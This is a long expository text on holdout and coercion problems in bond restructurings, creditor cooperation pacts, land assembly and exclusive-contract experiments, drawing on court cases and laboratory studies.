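In *Katz v. Oak Industries Inc*, Allen refused a bondholder's request to stop the exchange, even though he assumed its structure would force rational bondholders to accept. He thought the word "coercion" was too broad to settle the case, since it also covers parents who threaten to withhold a child's allowance. In his view, a company owes its bondholders only what their contract requires. So he asked whether the people who negotiated the bonds would clearly have prohibited this kind of offer if they had thought of it, and he found no sign that they would. Oak had offered the same inducement to every holder of a given bond. Some covenants would also have blocked the exchange itself, so Oak had a reason to remove them besides pressuring holders who refused.

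Allen argued that an exchange succeeds mainly because of its price. He asked readers to imagine how bondholders would respond to an offer of 10% of market value. In the example, that offer would fail because even a stripped bond is worth 30. But an offer of 40 could succeed, so his test shows only that some prices are too low for an exit consent to force through. The lowest price the company can offer depends on how much value the vote can take from bondholders who refuse.

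For most corporate bonds in the United States, Section 316(b) of the Trust Indenture Act of 1939 prevents a majority from changing how much a company must pay an individual bondholder, or when. A company that wants to reduce the debt must therefore make an exchange offer, which each bondholder can refuse. According to *The New Bond Workouts* (Bratton and Levitin, 2017), critics have called for the section's repeal because it makes such deals harder and pushes companies into costly bankruptcies.

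The protection is worth little if the company has nothing left to pay with. Education Management, an American operator of for-profit colleges, owed about $1.5 billion in 2014, mostly to lenders with a claim on its assets. Those lenders planned to seize the assets and sell them to a new subsidiary of the same parent company. Bondholders who agreed would get shares worth about a third of what their bonds promised. Those who refused would keep their bonds on the same payment terms, but the company that had issued them would have no assets left. Marblegate, an investment fund, refused and sued. A trial judge ruled that section 316(b) protected a bondholder's practical ability to collect. In January 2017 the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit reversed the ruling by two votes to one, holding that the section forbids only changes to the payment terms.

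English law had no equivalent rule for the bonds of Anglo Irish Bank, which the Irish government had rescued and nationalised. In October 2010 the bank offered holders of its 2017 notes 20 cents of new, government-guaranteed notes for each euro of the old ones. Those who accepted had to vote for a resolution allowing the bank to buy back any remaining notes at one cent per €1,000. The resolution needed three-quarters of the votes cast, and holders of 92% of the notes accepted the offer. Assénagon, a fund manager that held €17 million of the notes, refused and received €170 instead of €3.4 million of new notes.

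In *Assénagon Asset Management S.A. v Irish Bank Resolution Corporation Limited*, Briggs (2012) declared the resolution invalid for two reasons. First, the bank was not allowed to vote notes held for its own benefit, and by the time of the vote it had already agreed to take the notes of everyone who had accepted. Allen had rejected a similar argument in the Oak case, where bondholders consented at the same moment as they offered their bonds, and so still had a bondholder's interest in getting a good price. Second, Briggs found that the majority had abused its power. A majority must use its power over a minority for the benefit of the whole class, and in his view this vote served only to intimidate.

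The timetable added to the pressure, because bondholders had to accept by 19 November, four days before the meeting, and had little chance to find out whether the holders of more than a quarter of the notes would resist. A pivotal bondholder who preferred the old notes would have done better to refuse. The situation was therefore not quite the prisoner's dilemma that lawyers in the case compared it to, since in that game each player does better by giving in whatever the other does.

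Assénagon's lawyer accepted that it would be hard to criticise a "drag-along", his term for a scheme that let creditors who had refused the exchange take it after the vote. Such a scheme corresponds to the promise of equal terms in the example. English courts also allow some payments for yes votes. In a case decided two months earlier, a Brazilian company had paid bondholders who voted to postpone their interest, and the judge accepted the payments because the company had offered them openly to all bondholders. Briggs distinguished that case partly because postponing the interest could have helped all the bondholders by making a rescue possible.

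His distinction makes sense as a test of what the majority is trying to do, but it does not remove the pressure on individual bondholders. Suppose a vote would replace every bond in the example with one worth 40, and the company pays an extra 2 to those who vote yes. A bondholder who expects the resolution to pass will vote for it because she gets 42 instead of 40, even though she would get 50 if it failed. The payment leaves those who refuse worse off than those who vote yes, just as a penalty would.

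According to Credit Slips' *Exit Consents Killed in England?* (2012), the judgment could have a huge effect on restructurings by banks and governments. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb argued in *Exit Consents in Restructurings* that companies could still use exit consents in England.

### Whether bondholders lose

Exit consents can support good offers as well as bad ones, so theory alone cannot settle whether they harm bondholders. Kahan and Tuckman (1993), in *Do Bondholders Lose from Junk Bond Covenant Changes?*, looked at bond prices when companies asked holders of risky bonds to relax their covenants, and found that the bondholders gained on average. This counts against the idea that companies routinely use such votes to take value from bondholders. The bondholders may have been better organised than the simple model assumes.

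Gains over the earlier market price are an imperfect test, however, because that price may already reflect the expectation of a bad offer. The Anglo Irish exchange offered roughly the market price. Assénagon had paid about 42 cents on the euro for its notes before the Irish finance minister announced that holders of this kind of debt would have to bear losses. The price of 20 cents is therefore weak evidence of what the bondholders could have got by refusing together. The bank's lawyers argued that the bondholders would otherwise have faced legislation forcing losses on them. If so, the exchange may have been a reasonable deal.

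Holdouts do not always prevent agreement. Gilson, John and Lang (1990) found that about half of the financially distressed firms they studied from 1978 to 1987 restructured their debts out of court. Bratton and Levitin report that bond workouts have become more successful since 2008. In these workouts, companies make exchange offers to large institutional investors and use what Bratton and Levitin call "strong-arm tactics". Large investors can find one another and negotiate, which makes them less likely to hold out by accident. It should also make them harder to frighten, unless the company can set some of them against the rest.

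Bankruptcy can also bind holdouts. Under Chapter 11 of the American bankruptcy code, a class of creditors accepts a plan if its supporters hold at least two-thirds of the debt voted and make up more than half of the voters. Gertner and Scharfstein find that this law increases investment by distressed firms, but whether that is an improvement depends on how the firm has financed itself, because the extra investment may go into projects that aren't worthwhile.

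### Governments and collective action clauses

Governments cannot use a bankruptcy court, so a holdout can be a bigger problem for them than for a company. The Trust Indenture Act does not cover their bonds, but those issued under New York law used to require every holder's consent to a change in payment terms. Ecuador defaulted in 1999 and in 2000 offered bondholders new bonds with a face value about 40% lower. Those who accepted also voted to remove other protections from the old bonds, including their stock exchange listing and limits on pledging collateral to later creditors. Holders of about 97% of the debt took part.

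Lee Buchheit, a lawyer whose firm advised Ecuador, defended the method with the law professor Mitu Gulati in *Exit Consents in Sovereign Bond Exchanges* (2000). They pointed out that the contracts already let a majority change terms that did not concern payment. Using that power could discourage a few holders from demanding full payment after everyone else had accepted less. In the first example, this would correct the mistake of rejecting 60 in favour of 50. Their defence is weaker where bondholders would have been right to reject the offer, because the amendments put the same pressure on them to accept.

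Collective action clauses deal with holdouts more directly. They let a large majority change the payment terms for everyone, including those who vote no. Mexico popularised them in New York-law bonds in 2003, with a threshold of 75% for each bond issue. An investor could still block a change to a small issue by buying just over a quarter of it. In 2014 the International Capital Market Association, a trade body, published a clause that lets a government combine the votes on several issues. The change passes with 75% of the combined debt if the government makes the same offer to everyone. Otherwise, it needs two-thirds of the combined debt and more than half of each issue.

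Argentina's 2020 restructuring showed that a government may be able to win by choosing which votes to combine. Suppose it has one bond issue of 800, where 80% favour its offer, and another of 200, where only 40% do. Together, 72% are in favour, which meets the two-thirds threshold for the pool, but the smaller issue falls short of the half required in each issue. Argentina initially reserved the right to drop issues from the pool after seeing the votes. In the example, it could drop the smaller issue and bind everyone in the larger one.

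It could then return to the smaller issue and combine its votes with those of investors who had already accepted. If 90% of the larger group now voted yes, as they might with little left to lose, the total in favour would be 800 out of 1,000, enough to bind the smaller issue even though most of its holders still object. Investors called this the Pac-Man strategy, after the video game character that swallows everything in its path. They objected to both tactics, and Argentina agreed to limits on them before the exchange in August. Holders of about 93.5% of the eligible debt accepted, and the clauses raised the share exchanged to 99%.

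The clauses offer good protection when everyone voting has the same interest in the result. Investors who have already accepted the new terms have a different interest, and their votes are cheap to buy for the same reason as the votes of committee members with a small θ.

### Moving ahead of the other lenders

In an "uptier" deal, a company gives some of its lenders a claim that ranks ahead of the others, usually in return for new money or a reduction in what it owes them. Segal notes that when a creditor swaps old debt for more senior debt, the debt she gives up leaves more for the other creditors, but she is now paid before them. Gertner and Scharfstein found that the combined effect on them can be harmful.

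Suppose ten lenders have each lent a company 100, and its assets are worth 600. If they share equally, each gets 60. The company offers any six of them new loans of 80 that rank first. The six take 480 between them and leave 120 for the other four, or 30 each. The company cuts its debt by 120, and each of the six gains 20 at the expense of the other four, who lose 30 each. A lender who dislikes the deal may still take it, because someone else may take her place if she refuses.

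This pressure works only while creditors who accept do better than those who refuse. If the company offered 55, the six would take 330 and leave 270 for the other four, or 67.50 each, so nobody would want to be among the six. A company that only changes the order of payment must therefore pay its chosen majority at least an equal share. A company that uses an exit consent can pay less, because it can weaken the refusers' claims without giving the value they lose to those who accept.

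The best-known case concerns Serta Simmons, an American mattress company. In 2020 a majority of its lenders provided $200 million of new money and exchanged about $1.2 billion of old loans for $875 million of new ones. All the new debt ranked ahead of the old loans that remained. The loan contract entitled each lender to a proportional share of repayments, with an exception for "open market" purchases. On 31 December 2024 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that the exchange did not qualify for the exception, because an open market purchase had to take place on the market where investors ordinarily trade such loans, and Serta had negotiated privately with chosen lenders.

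On the same day, a New York appeals court reached a different result for Mitel, a telecommunications company whose contract let it purchase loans without using the open market. The decisions are consistent because the contracts differed, but they leave lenders dependent on the wording of each loan agreement. Many lenders now ask for clauses that prevent a majority from lowering their repayment priority without their consent, or at least without offering them the same deal.

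Incora, an aircraft parts supplier, went further and created some of the votes it needed. In 2022 it wanted to remove the collateral behind some of its notes, which required the consent of holders of two-thirds of those notes. Its supporters held less than that, so Incora sold them another $250 million of the notes before the vote. A bankruptcy judge ruled in 2024 that this had violated the other noteholders' rights, but a federal district judge disagreed in December 2025.

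### Lenders who agree not to deal separately

Lenders have responded to these deals with cooperation agreements, binding pacts like those that protect the committee of five. In the example with ten lenders, five could deny the company its majority by agreeing to refuse any offer not open to all ten. In *Cooperation, Not a Cartel*, Cleary Gottlieb notes borrowers' complaint that such agreements make it hard to "divide and conquer" their creditors.

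A majority can also use a pact against the other creditors. In 2025 Selecta, a Swiss vending machine company, reached a restructuring deal with bondholders who had made such a pact, called a cooperation agreement. Creditors outside the pact sued in New York, claiming that it had stopped its members from supporting any alternative. According to Bloomberg's *Selecta, Majority Lenders Ask Judge to Toss Antitrust Suit*, this was the first lawsuit to challenge the legality of such a pact. The majority replied that all creditors had received new debt and shares in proportion to their holdings, and that pacts help companies avoid more expensive bankruptcies.

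The second suit came from a borrower. The Star's *Altice USA alleges ‘illegal cartel’ among creditors* (2025) recounts that lenders to Altice USA, an American cable company since renamed Optimum Communications, prepared a pact in 2024 because they feared it would move assets beyond their reach. Optimum, which then owed about $26 billion, sued them in November 2025. According to Mondaq's *Optimum's Shot Across The Bow*, it claimed that the lenders were boycotting it by refusing to deal separately, and fixing prices by making it negotiate with a single committee instead of seeking discounts from each lender. Optimum said the pact covered 99% of its debt. It later added that members could deal with it only if two-thirds of the creditors approved, according to MLex's *Optimum Communications files amended US claims against debt holders over boycott* (2026).

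A pact that covers almost all the debt, like the committee's, can also be used to demand most of the gain from a deal, or so much that there is no deal. But Optimum's preferred alternative, bargaining with each lender alone, also makes uptier deals possible. National Law Review's *The Antitrust Attack on Co-op Agreements Is a Stunt*, which sides with minority lenders, argues that members of a pact are not really competitors, because they share a loan contract that already requires them to act together. This argument is more persuasive for existing loans than for new ones, where lenders would normally compete. The article also predicts that courts will object to particular terms, such as fixed voting commitments or penalties for talking to the borrower, without banning the pacts altogether.

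The lenders asked the judge to dismiss the case in February 2026. In June, Optimum moved its eastern operations into a subsidiary beyond the creditors' reach, the sort of move they had feared. The creditors sued in September, alleging that the company had threatened to put assets out of reach unless they exchanged their loans for new ones worth billions less. Optimum denied the allegations and said its deals complied with its debt agreements (Neenan, 2026, *Creditors Sue Optimum, Allege Fraudulent Schemes to Address Billions in Debt*).

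By October the two sides were close to a deal that would give the lenders control of the company and settle the litigation, according to press reports summarised by Hearn in *Debt-Plagued ISP Optimum Close to Handing the Keys to Lenders, Resolving Litigation*. Geoghegan (2026), in *Optimum Eyes Deal In Apollo, BlackRock Debt Antitrust Suit*, reported that Optimum asked in November for a 30-day pause in the antitrust case to allow negotiations. Hooke (2026), in *Optimum risks default after missing a $76 million payment*, reported that the company had 30 days left to pay before its creditors could try to seize collateral. A settlement would end the suit without a final ruling on whether lenders may bind themselves in this way.

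## Land assembly, where every owner can block the deal

A company can often restructure its debts even if a few creditors refuse, but a developer who needs four adjoining plots for one building may have no use for three. Each owner can then block the project alone, like a committee member when a vote must be unanimous. Because every owner is pivotal, the methods that win over a majority for almost nothing don't work.

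Suppose each of the four plots is worth 10 to its owner. The whole site is worth 150 to the developer, but any smaller part is worth nothing to it, so the project would create a gain of 110. If the developer could make take-it-or-leave-it offers, it would pay 40 in total and keep the entire gain. The price of 50 for a unanimous committee also assumes that the buyer can make such offers.

If the owners name their prices instead, one who expects the other three to ask for 10 each can ask for 120 and take the whole gain herself. But they can't all do this. If each asks for 60, the total is 240 and the deal fails. No owner can save the deal by lowering her own price, because the other three are asking for 180 in total, which is already more than the buyer will pay. Unanimity ensures that owners who sell get at least what their plots are worth to them, but it doesn't determine how much more they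 get or whether they sell at all.

### Why it can pay to sell last

Miceli and Segerson (2011), in *Sequential Bargaining, Land Assembly, and the Holdout Problem*, study a developer who buys plots one at a time and cannot cancel a purchase. The developer and each owner split equally whatever they gain by agreeing, compared with what each would have if their talks failed.

The calculation starts with the last owner. By then the developer holds three plots that are worthless to it without the fourth, and it can't recover what it paid for them. The fourth plot is therefore worth 150 to the developer and 10 to its owner, and they agree on 80. The third owner knows the last will get 80, which leaves 70 to bargain over, so her price is 40. The same reasoning gives 20 for the second owner and 10 for the first.

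These prices add up to 150. If the site were worth any less, the developer would expect a loss and wouldn't start, even though the project benefits the group whenever the site is worth more than 40. The minimum site value roughly doubles with each extra plot. With ten plots, which are worth 100 to their owners, the site would have to be worth at least 10,230.

If the developer can resell single plots for the 10 they are worth to their owners, every worthwhile project goes ahead, although later sellers still get more. Miceli and Segerson conclude that projects fail because a developer that stops halfway is left with land worth less to it than to the people who sold it.

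The advantage of selling last may be weaker in practice. Swope, Wielgus and colleagues (2011), in *Contracts, Behavior, and the Land-assembly Problem*, tested bargaining order in a laboratory experiment with two sellers, who had full information and lost nothing by waiting. The last seller had no advantage, and when one seller did better, it was the first.

### When only the owners know what their plots are worth

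The developer in this example knows each plot is worth 10 to its owner. Suppose instead that each owner privately values her plot at anything between 0 and 20, with all values equally likely, and that the site is worth 15 per plot to the developer. If the developer offers each owner 15, the most it can afford, each accepts with probability 0.75.

| Number of plots | Chance that the project is worthwhile | Chance that every owner accepts 15 |
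|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 4 | 96% | 32% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 6% |
| 20 | Almost 100% | 0.3% |

As the number of plots grows, the project becomes almost certain to fail, even though it also becomes almost certain to be worthwhile. Replacing the single offer with a cleverer procedure does not solve this. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, proved that when everyone must agree and people's private values are independent, the probability that a group approves a worthwhile project goes to zero as the group grows. This can happen even if everybody knows that the project is worthwhile.

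Each owner gains by exaggerating how much she values her plot. In a large group, one owner's exaggeration is unlikely to decide whether the deal fails, but it still raises her payment. In Louis-Sidois and Musolff's model of majority voting, uncertainty about losses lets the buyer pay less because members doubt that their votes will matter, but under unanimity an owner knows that her consent matters.

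The result is less bleak if the owners' values are correlated, as house values on one street often are. Pesendorfer (1998), in *Pollution claim settlements under correlated information*, found that when losses are correlated, the problem eases as the number of people involved grows. Weaker rights can also help. Neeman (1999), in *Property Rights and Efficiency of Voluntary Bargaining under Asymmetric Information*, considers residents who can each insist that a factory keep its output below a certain level but cannot forbid production altogether. This gives them less reason to exaggerate their losses, and bargaining can be efficient if the level is set suitably.

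### Premiums in Los Angeles and delays in the laboratory

If developers could assemble land easily, they would keep doing so until a plot sold for assembly was worth no more than a similar plot sold for redevelopment on its own. Brooks and Lutz (2016), in *From Today's City to Tomorrow's City*, tested this by following 2.2 million parcels in Los Angeles County over eleven years. To isolate the price of the land, they compared land sold for assembly with properties whose buyers soon demolished the building. They found that land sold for assembly carried a premium of 15 to 40%.

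Developers assembling land paid more per square foot for small plots than for large ones, according to the American Economic Association's *Is it too hard for cities to get denser?* (2016). Small plots ought to be worth less per square foot because they have fewer uses, but one would expect the higher price if a small owner can block a project as easily as a large one. A premium for land in assemblies is weaker evidence on its own, because strict zoning could also make large sites scarce and expensive. It also doesn't show how many projects failed, since only completed sales have a price.

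Laboratory studies can observe failed deals directly. In *An Experimental Study of the Holdout Problem in a Multilateral Bargaining Game* (Cadigan, Schmitt and colleagues, 2009), sellers commonly held out and on average earned more by doing so, but nearly all deals eventually closed when bargaining could continue for several periods. In *The holdout problem and urban sprawl* (Cadigan, Schmitt and colleagues, 2011), the buyer earned less as the number of sellers rose from one to four.

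Buyers held out as well as sellers in Winn and McCarter's *Who's Holding Out?* (2016), an experiment in which a buyer needed both of two plots and didn't know what they were worth to their owners. Delay and failed deals cost the participants 18.1% of the available gain. Sellers rejected a profitable offer in 22.6% of cases, but 60% of buyers' final offers were lower than would have been best for the buyers themselves. Winn and McCarter point out that in most earlier experiments sellers could earn money only by selling at a high price, whereas real owners can keep and enjoy their land.

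### How developers weaken the owners' position

Developers use several methods to reduce the price, and they affect an owner's power to block the project in different ways.

**Buying in secret.** In 1964 Walt Disney wanted a large area of Florida swampland divided among hundreds of owners. His company bought through shell companies, so its purchases looked unrelated. Prices jumped after a newspaper revealed the plan in October 1965, but by then the company had thousands of acres. Every owner is still pivotal in such a deal, but secrecy keeps her from knowing it. Secrecy can help even if it ends before the last purchase. If the first three owners in the example sell for 10 each and only the last learns of the project, the developer pays 110 and keeps 40. In the voting models, by contrast, the buyer often needs members to know about its other offers.

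A developer can take an option on each plot, which gives it the right, but not the obligation, to buy at an agreed price. If talks with the last owner fail, the developer can let its other options lapse and lose nothing. Every owner is still pivotal, but the last has no more bargaining power than the first. In Miceli and Segerson's model, the developer and the four owners then share the gain of 110 equally, so each plot costs 32 and every worthwhile project goes ahead.

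Even with options, owners share in gains that the developer has already paid to create. If the developer buys outright, it keeps only a sixteenth of any extra value its planning adds to a four-plot site. With options it would keep a fifth, which is still a weak incentive to spend money on plans before bargaining starts.

Contracts that take effect only if every owner sells have a similar purpose. Collins and Isaac (2012), in *Holdout*, tested them with one buyer who needed the units of all four sellers. The contracts made agreement easier but did not leave buyers significantly better off. Participants could exchange messages, and Collins and Isaac saw more collusion among the sellers when the contracts were conditional. They suggest that sellers were more willing to act together because they could divide the money more equally.

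A developer can also offer to pay willing sellers if too few of the others agree. Suppose it offers 20 for each of the four plots, conditional on getting them all, and 1 to anyone who accepts if the deal falls through. Without the extra 1, four refusals are an equilibrium, because one acceptance would change nothing. The extra 1 makes accepting better whatever the others do, as long as refusing won't bring a higher offer later. Buterin's attacker used the same device when it promised to reward voters only if its attack failed.

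Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026) reports an experiment by Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas with bonuses of this kind. In the second half of the sessions, the bonus increased sales by 35%, and groups reached the required number of sellers nearly twice as often.

An owner loses her veto if the developer can do without her plot. In 2005 Edith Macefield refused $750,000 for her house in Seattle, and the developers built a shopping centre around it on three sides. In one of Cadigan and colleagues' experimental treatments, the buyer needed only two of three plots. Winn and McCarter report that all 64 groups in it reached a deal, taking an average of 1.85 rounds out of a possible ten. Even an inferior substitute helps. When Winn and McCarter gave their own buyers one, the share of profitable offers that sellers rejected fell from 22.6% to 6.7%.

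Compulsory purchase, or eminent domain, lets a government take land for public use if it pays compensation, normally the market price. This removes the veto, because an owner who refuses to sell gets the price a court sets. If her plot is worth 10 to her but 7 on the market, she will accept 7. The developer could then buy four such plots for 28 and build something worth 35, even though the plots are worth 40 to their owners.

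In Winn and McCarter's laboratory experiment, eminent domain did no better than leaving owners free to refuse. Participants lost 18.6% of the available gain, partly because they spent money trying to influence the court's price and partly because some owners had to sell land they valued more than the buyer did. Outside the laboratory, the city of Modesto, California, spent $180,000 on legal fees in 2013 to buy a strip of land for $120,000.

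The table compares the methods for the site worth 150, assuming that a court would set the price of each plot at 10.

| Method | Total paid to the four owners | Developer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Final purchases, one at a time | 150 | 0 |
| The same, with the first three in secret | 110 | 40 |
| Options on all four plots | 128 | 22 |
| Compulsory purchase | 40 | 110 |

### When a majority can sell

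Some laws replace each owner's veto with a majority vote that binds everyone. Selling a whole apartment block in Singapore used to require every owner's consent. A 1999 amendment to the Land Titles (Strata) Act reduced this to 80% for blocks at least ten years old and 90% for newer ones, counted by each owner's share in the property.

Japan has long let four-fifths of owners approve the rebuilding of a condominium. Amendments that took effect in April 2026 lowered this to three-quarters for buildings with certain defects, such as poor earthquake resistance. Similar majorities can now approve a joint sale of the building and its land, which generally needed unanimity before. Courts can also exclude untraceable owners from the count. In a block of 100 flats with ten such owners, this lowers the four-fifths threshold from 80 votes, or 89% of the owners who can be reached, to 72.

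The threshold determines which owner's price matters. Suppose a buyer offers the same price for every flat in a large block, and the owners' values are again spread evenly between 0 and 20.

| Share of owners who must agree | Price per flat | Share of owners who lose |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 10 | 50% |
| Three-quarters | 15 | 25% |
| Four-fifths | 16 | 20% |
| Nine-tenths | 18 | 10% |
| All | 20 | None |

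When the law requires only a fixed share of owners to agree, the price per flat is about the same for 100 flats as for 1,000. The number of owners matters a great deal under unanimity, because each extra owner might refuse.

Under these rules a minority is usually outvoted, not bought cheaply. An owner gets the sale price however she votes, so she has no reason to support a price below her own value. But the majority may approve a sale that does more harm than good. Suppose four flats in a block of five are worth 10 each to their owners and the fifth is worth 30. A buyer who values the site at 65 offers 12 for each flat. The sale passes by four votes to one, although the flats are worth 70 in total to their owners.

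Separate payments for votes would bring back the committee's problem. Suppose each of five flats is worth 10, four owners must agree, and the buyer offers only 6 per flat. The buyer also promises each owner a penny for voting yes and another 4 if that vote is decisive. All five then vote yes, so no single vote is decisive, and the buyer gets flats worth 50 for 30.05. A rule that divides the proceeds fairly therefore does little to protect owners unless it also covers side payments.

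Singapore's law addresses some of these dangers. It blocks a sale that is not in good faith, judged by the price, the way the owners divide the proceeds, and any relationship between the buyer and the owners. It also blocks a sale if an objector would get less than she paid for her flat, though this does not compensate her for a personal attachment to it. In 2009 the Court of Appeal set aside the S$500 million sale of Horizon Towers, partly because two members of the sale committee had bought extra flats there and so had a conflict of interest. In Japan, supporters of a rebuilding can require objectors to sell to them at the market price.

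Michael Heller and Roderick Hills proposed a version for whole neighbourhoods in *Land Assembly Districts* (2008). The owners in a district would bargain with a developer together and decide by majority vote whether to sell. Any owner could opt out and receive the usual compensation for compulsory purchase. If the four owners in the first example bargained as one seller and split the gain equally with the developer, they would get 95 in total, almost 24 each. This is less than they would get with options but more than twice what compulsory purchase would pay. An owner who valued her plot at 30 would still lose, because she would get only the market price if she opted out.

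## Laboratory tests with paid participants

In theory, the amount an incumbent must pay customers to keep a rival out ranges from nothing to the full losses of those it must sign, depending largely on what customers expect one another to do. Economists have tested this by paying people to play the incumbent and its customers. The experimenters set the profits and losses, and they can record rejected offers as well as accepted ones.

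In Landeo and Spier's 2009 experiment, one participant played the incumbent and two played customers. The incumbent offered each customer one of four possible payments, and the customers then decided simultaneously whether to sign. One signature was enough to keep the rival out, so the rival could enter only if both customers refused, in which case the incumbent earned nothing.

Landeo and Spier varied three features of the game. Some incumbents had to make both customers the same offer, while others could make them different offers. Some customers could tell each other what they intended to do, but these statements weren't binding. In some sessions a computer repeated the offers a human incumbent had made in an earlier session, and the customers knew this.

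Landeo's (2015) survey of this research, *Exclusionary Vertical Restraints and Antitrust*, concludes that exclusion may be surprisingly easy. Customers who could not talk to each other often failed to refuse together, even when the incumbent had to treat them equally. When they could talk and the incumbent had to treat them equally, exclusion was less likely and incumbents offered more. But among customers who could talk, exclusion was more common when the incumbent could offer them different terms, and incumbents then made divide-and-conquer offers more often.

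This pattern fits Segal and Whinston's analysis, in which customers who can talk to each other can resist low offers, but exclusion still works if some of them are paid in full. When customers could not talk, allowing different offers to different customers did not raise the exclusion rate, presumably because modest offers to both already had a good chance of working.

Customers signed more often when a person had chosen the payments than when a computer had copied them, at least when customers could talk. The theory does not explain this difference. Landeo suggests that customers may feel they owe something to a person who makes a fair offer, but not to an absent rival. If so, a sense of fairness can also help an incumbent.

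In a follow-up published in 2012, Landeo and Spier added a fourth participant to play the rival, who made no decisions and earned money only if both customers refused. Customers still signed more often when a human made the offers. But when the rival could send them messages, they signed less often and incumbents offered more. The messages could not change anyone's payoff, so they probably worked by helping each customer expect the other to refuse. A real rival could also offer the customers money, which this experiment did not allow.

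Smith (2011), in *An experimental study of exclusive contracts*, varied the number of customers and the share of them the incumbent needed to sign up, always with equal offers. The number of customers had no significant effect. Exclusion was less common when the incumbent needed a larger share, which makes sense because fewer customers then have to refuse together to stop it. As in Landeo and Spier's experiment, exclusion was also less common when customers could talk. Segal and Whinston's condition for guaranteed exclusion also depends on the share and not on the number of customers, but it applies to discriminatory offers, so Smith's results do not test it directly.

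### What exclusion cost in Copenhagen

In *Naked exclusion in the lab*, Boone, Müller and Suetens (2011) compared simultaneous offers with offers made one at a time. They recruited 198 students at the University of Copenhagen, who earned €19 each on average. Each student played 20 rounds in a fixed role, in groups of one incumbent and two customers that changed after every round. The instructions used neutral labels and did not mention a rival.

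If both customers refused, each earned 500 points. If either signed, each earned 165, plus any payment she had accepted. Each customer therefore lost 335 points from exclusion, before any payment. The incumbent earned 50 points if both refused, and otherwise 500 minus the payments. This market is the same as in the example with ninety retailers, apart from rounding and 50 points added to everyone's earnings.

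Compensating both customers would cost 670 points, but exclusion was worth 450 to the incumbent. An incumbent that had to make equal offers could therefore profit only if the customers failed to coordinate on refusing. One that could make different offers could pay 336 to one customer and nothing to the other. If it approached the customers in turn, the first should sign for 0 or 1, because she knows that if she refused, the incumbent would pay the second 336.

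| How the incumbent makes its offers | Predicted exclusion rate | Observed exclusion rate | Predicted total payment | Average total payment when exclusion occurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same amount to both, at once | 0 to 100% | 53% | 0 to 450 | 286 |
| Amounts may differ, at once | 100% | 59% | 0 to 336 | 254 |
| In turn, second customer sees the first offer | 100% | 81% | 0 or 1 | 248 |
| In turn, second customer does not see it | 100% | 74% | 0 or 1 | 261 |

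Exclusion was more common when incumbents approached customers in turn, as the theory of sequential offers suggests, but it was far from free. Average payments in the four treatments were 37% to 43% of the customers' combined loss of 670. Incumbents still profited from exclusion, but even in the most favourable treatment they earned only 214 points a round, compared with a predicted figure of about 500.

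Boone and colleagues suggest that antitrust authorities should be alert when a dominant firm signs customers one after another, since a firm that wants exclusivity for efficiency reasons doesn't need to stagger its contracts. But ordinary contracts are also renewed at different times, so staggered dates alone are weak evidence.

When incumbents made both offers at once, the freedom to discriminate had no significant effect on exclusion, as Landeo and Spier had found for customers who could not talk. About 27% of the pairs of offers included one of more than 335 points, which should have guaranteed success. Incumbents earned an average of 119 points from these divide-and-conquer offers, compared with 183 from the others. They earned the most, 208 points, when they offered both customers moderate amounts and relied on at least one of them to sign.

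Divide-and-conquer offers earned less partly because customers refused 29% of all payments above 335. If the other customer also refuses, a customer who turns down 336 gives up only one point and saves the other customer 335. She might refuse out of kindness to the other customer or to punish the incumbent. The choices don't show which, but either motive can lead her to refuse an offer that pays only slightly more than refusing.

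The acceptance and exclusion rates imply that, when offers were equal, exactly one customer signed in more than a third of the markets, whereas the theory predicts that customers who do not randomise will either both sign an equal offer below 335 or both refuse it. The customer who signed would have done better to refuse, and the other got nothing for refusing.

Boone and colleagues also ran a simultaneous treatment in which each customer saw only their own offer. If customers have passive beliefs, the incumbent should get both signatures for nothing. Incumbents paid significantly less than in the treatment with equal offers, but the exclusion rate was about the same. This does not support the prediction that secret offers lead to free exclusion, and neither does Landeo and Spier's finding that secrecy hindered profitable exclusion.

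### Why the first customer did not sign for nothing

The next table shows how often customers in Copenhagen accepted offers of different sizes. For sequential offers, it covers only the first customer.

| Payment offered | Same offer to both, at once | First customer, if the second sees her offer | First customer, if the second does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 35 | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| 36 to 135 | 5% | 43% | 31% |
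| 136 to 235 | 36% | 63% | 60% |
| 236 to 335 | 48% | 82% | 69% |
| Above 335 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Customers accepted low offers more often when they were approached in turn. With payments between 36 and 135 points, only 5% of customers signed when both decided at the same time, but 43% and 31% of first customers did. By these percentages, first customers still turned down all but one of 41 offers of 35 points or less. Incumbents made few such offers and typically offered first customers about 185 points.

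Boone and colleagues compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Responders often reject small shares, and proposers learn to offer more. Boone and colleagues also show that the first payment would be about 196 points if the incumbent split the gain from each deal equally with the customer.

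But a first customer who cared only about her own earnings also had a good reason to refuse a token payment. After a first refusal, the rival got in 49% of the time when the second customer could see the first offer and 57% of the time when she could not, although in theory the incumbent would buy the second customer and make the refusal futile. Refusing was therefore worth about 0.49 × 335 = 164 points in the first case and 191 in the second. The usual first offer was close to both figures.

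After the first customer refused, more than a third of incumbents offered the second customer too little, 335 or less, and she usually refused. These low offers account for roughly 70% of the cases in which the rival got in. In the rest, the second customer turned down a payment that would have left her better off. Customers did this in 25% to 30% of the cases where the incumbent offered enough. Even if incumbents had always offered enough, these refusals would have made a first refusal worth between 84 and 101 points.

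The free purchase in the theory therefore depends on a threat that incumbents often did not carry out, perhaps because paying 336 after a refusal left them little profit. First customers could benefit from how easily incumbents gave in.

Once the first customer had signed, incumbents behaved much as the theory predicts. They offered the second customer an average of only about 6 points in one treatment and 4 in the other. She lost 335 points whatever she answered, because refusing could no longer bring in the rival.

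### What experience changed

Participants played twenty rounds, so they had time to learn. When incumbents made equal offers, the cost of exclusion rose by about four points a round. When incumbents approached customers in turn and the second customer could see the first offer, the cost fell by about two points a round but was still above 200 at the end. In all three treatments that allowed discrimination, customers' earnings fell over time, and there was weaker evidence that exclusion became more common. So experience helped incumbents when they could treat customers differently, but exclusion was still far from free.

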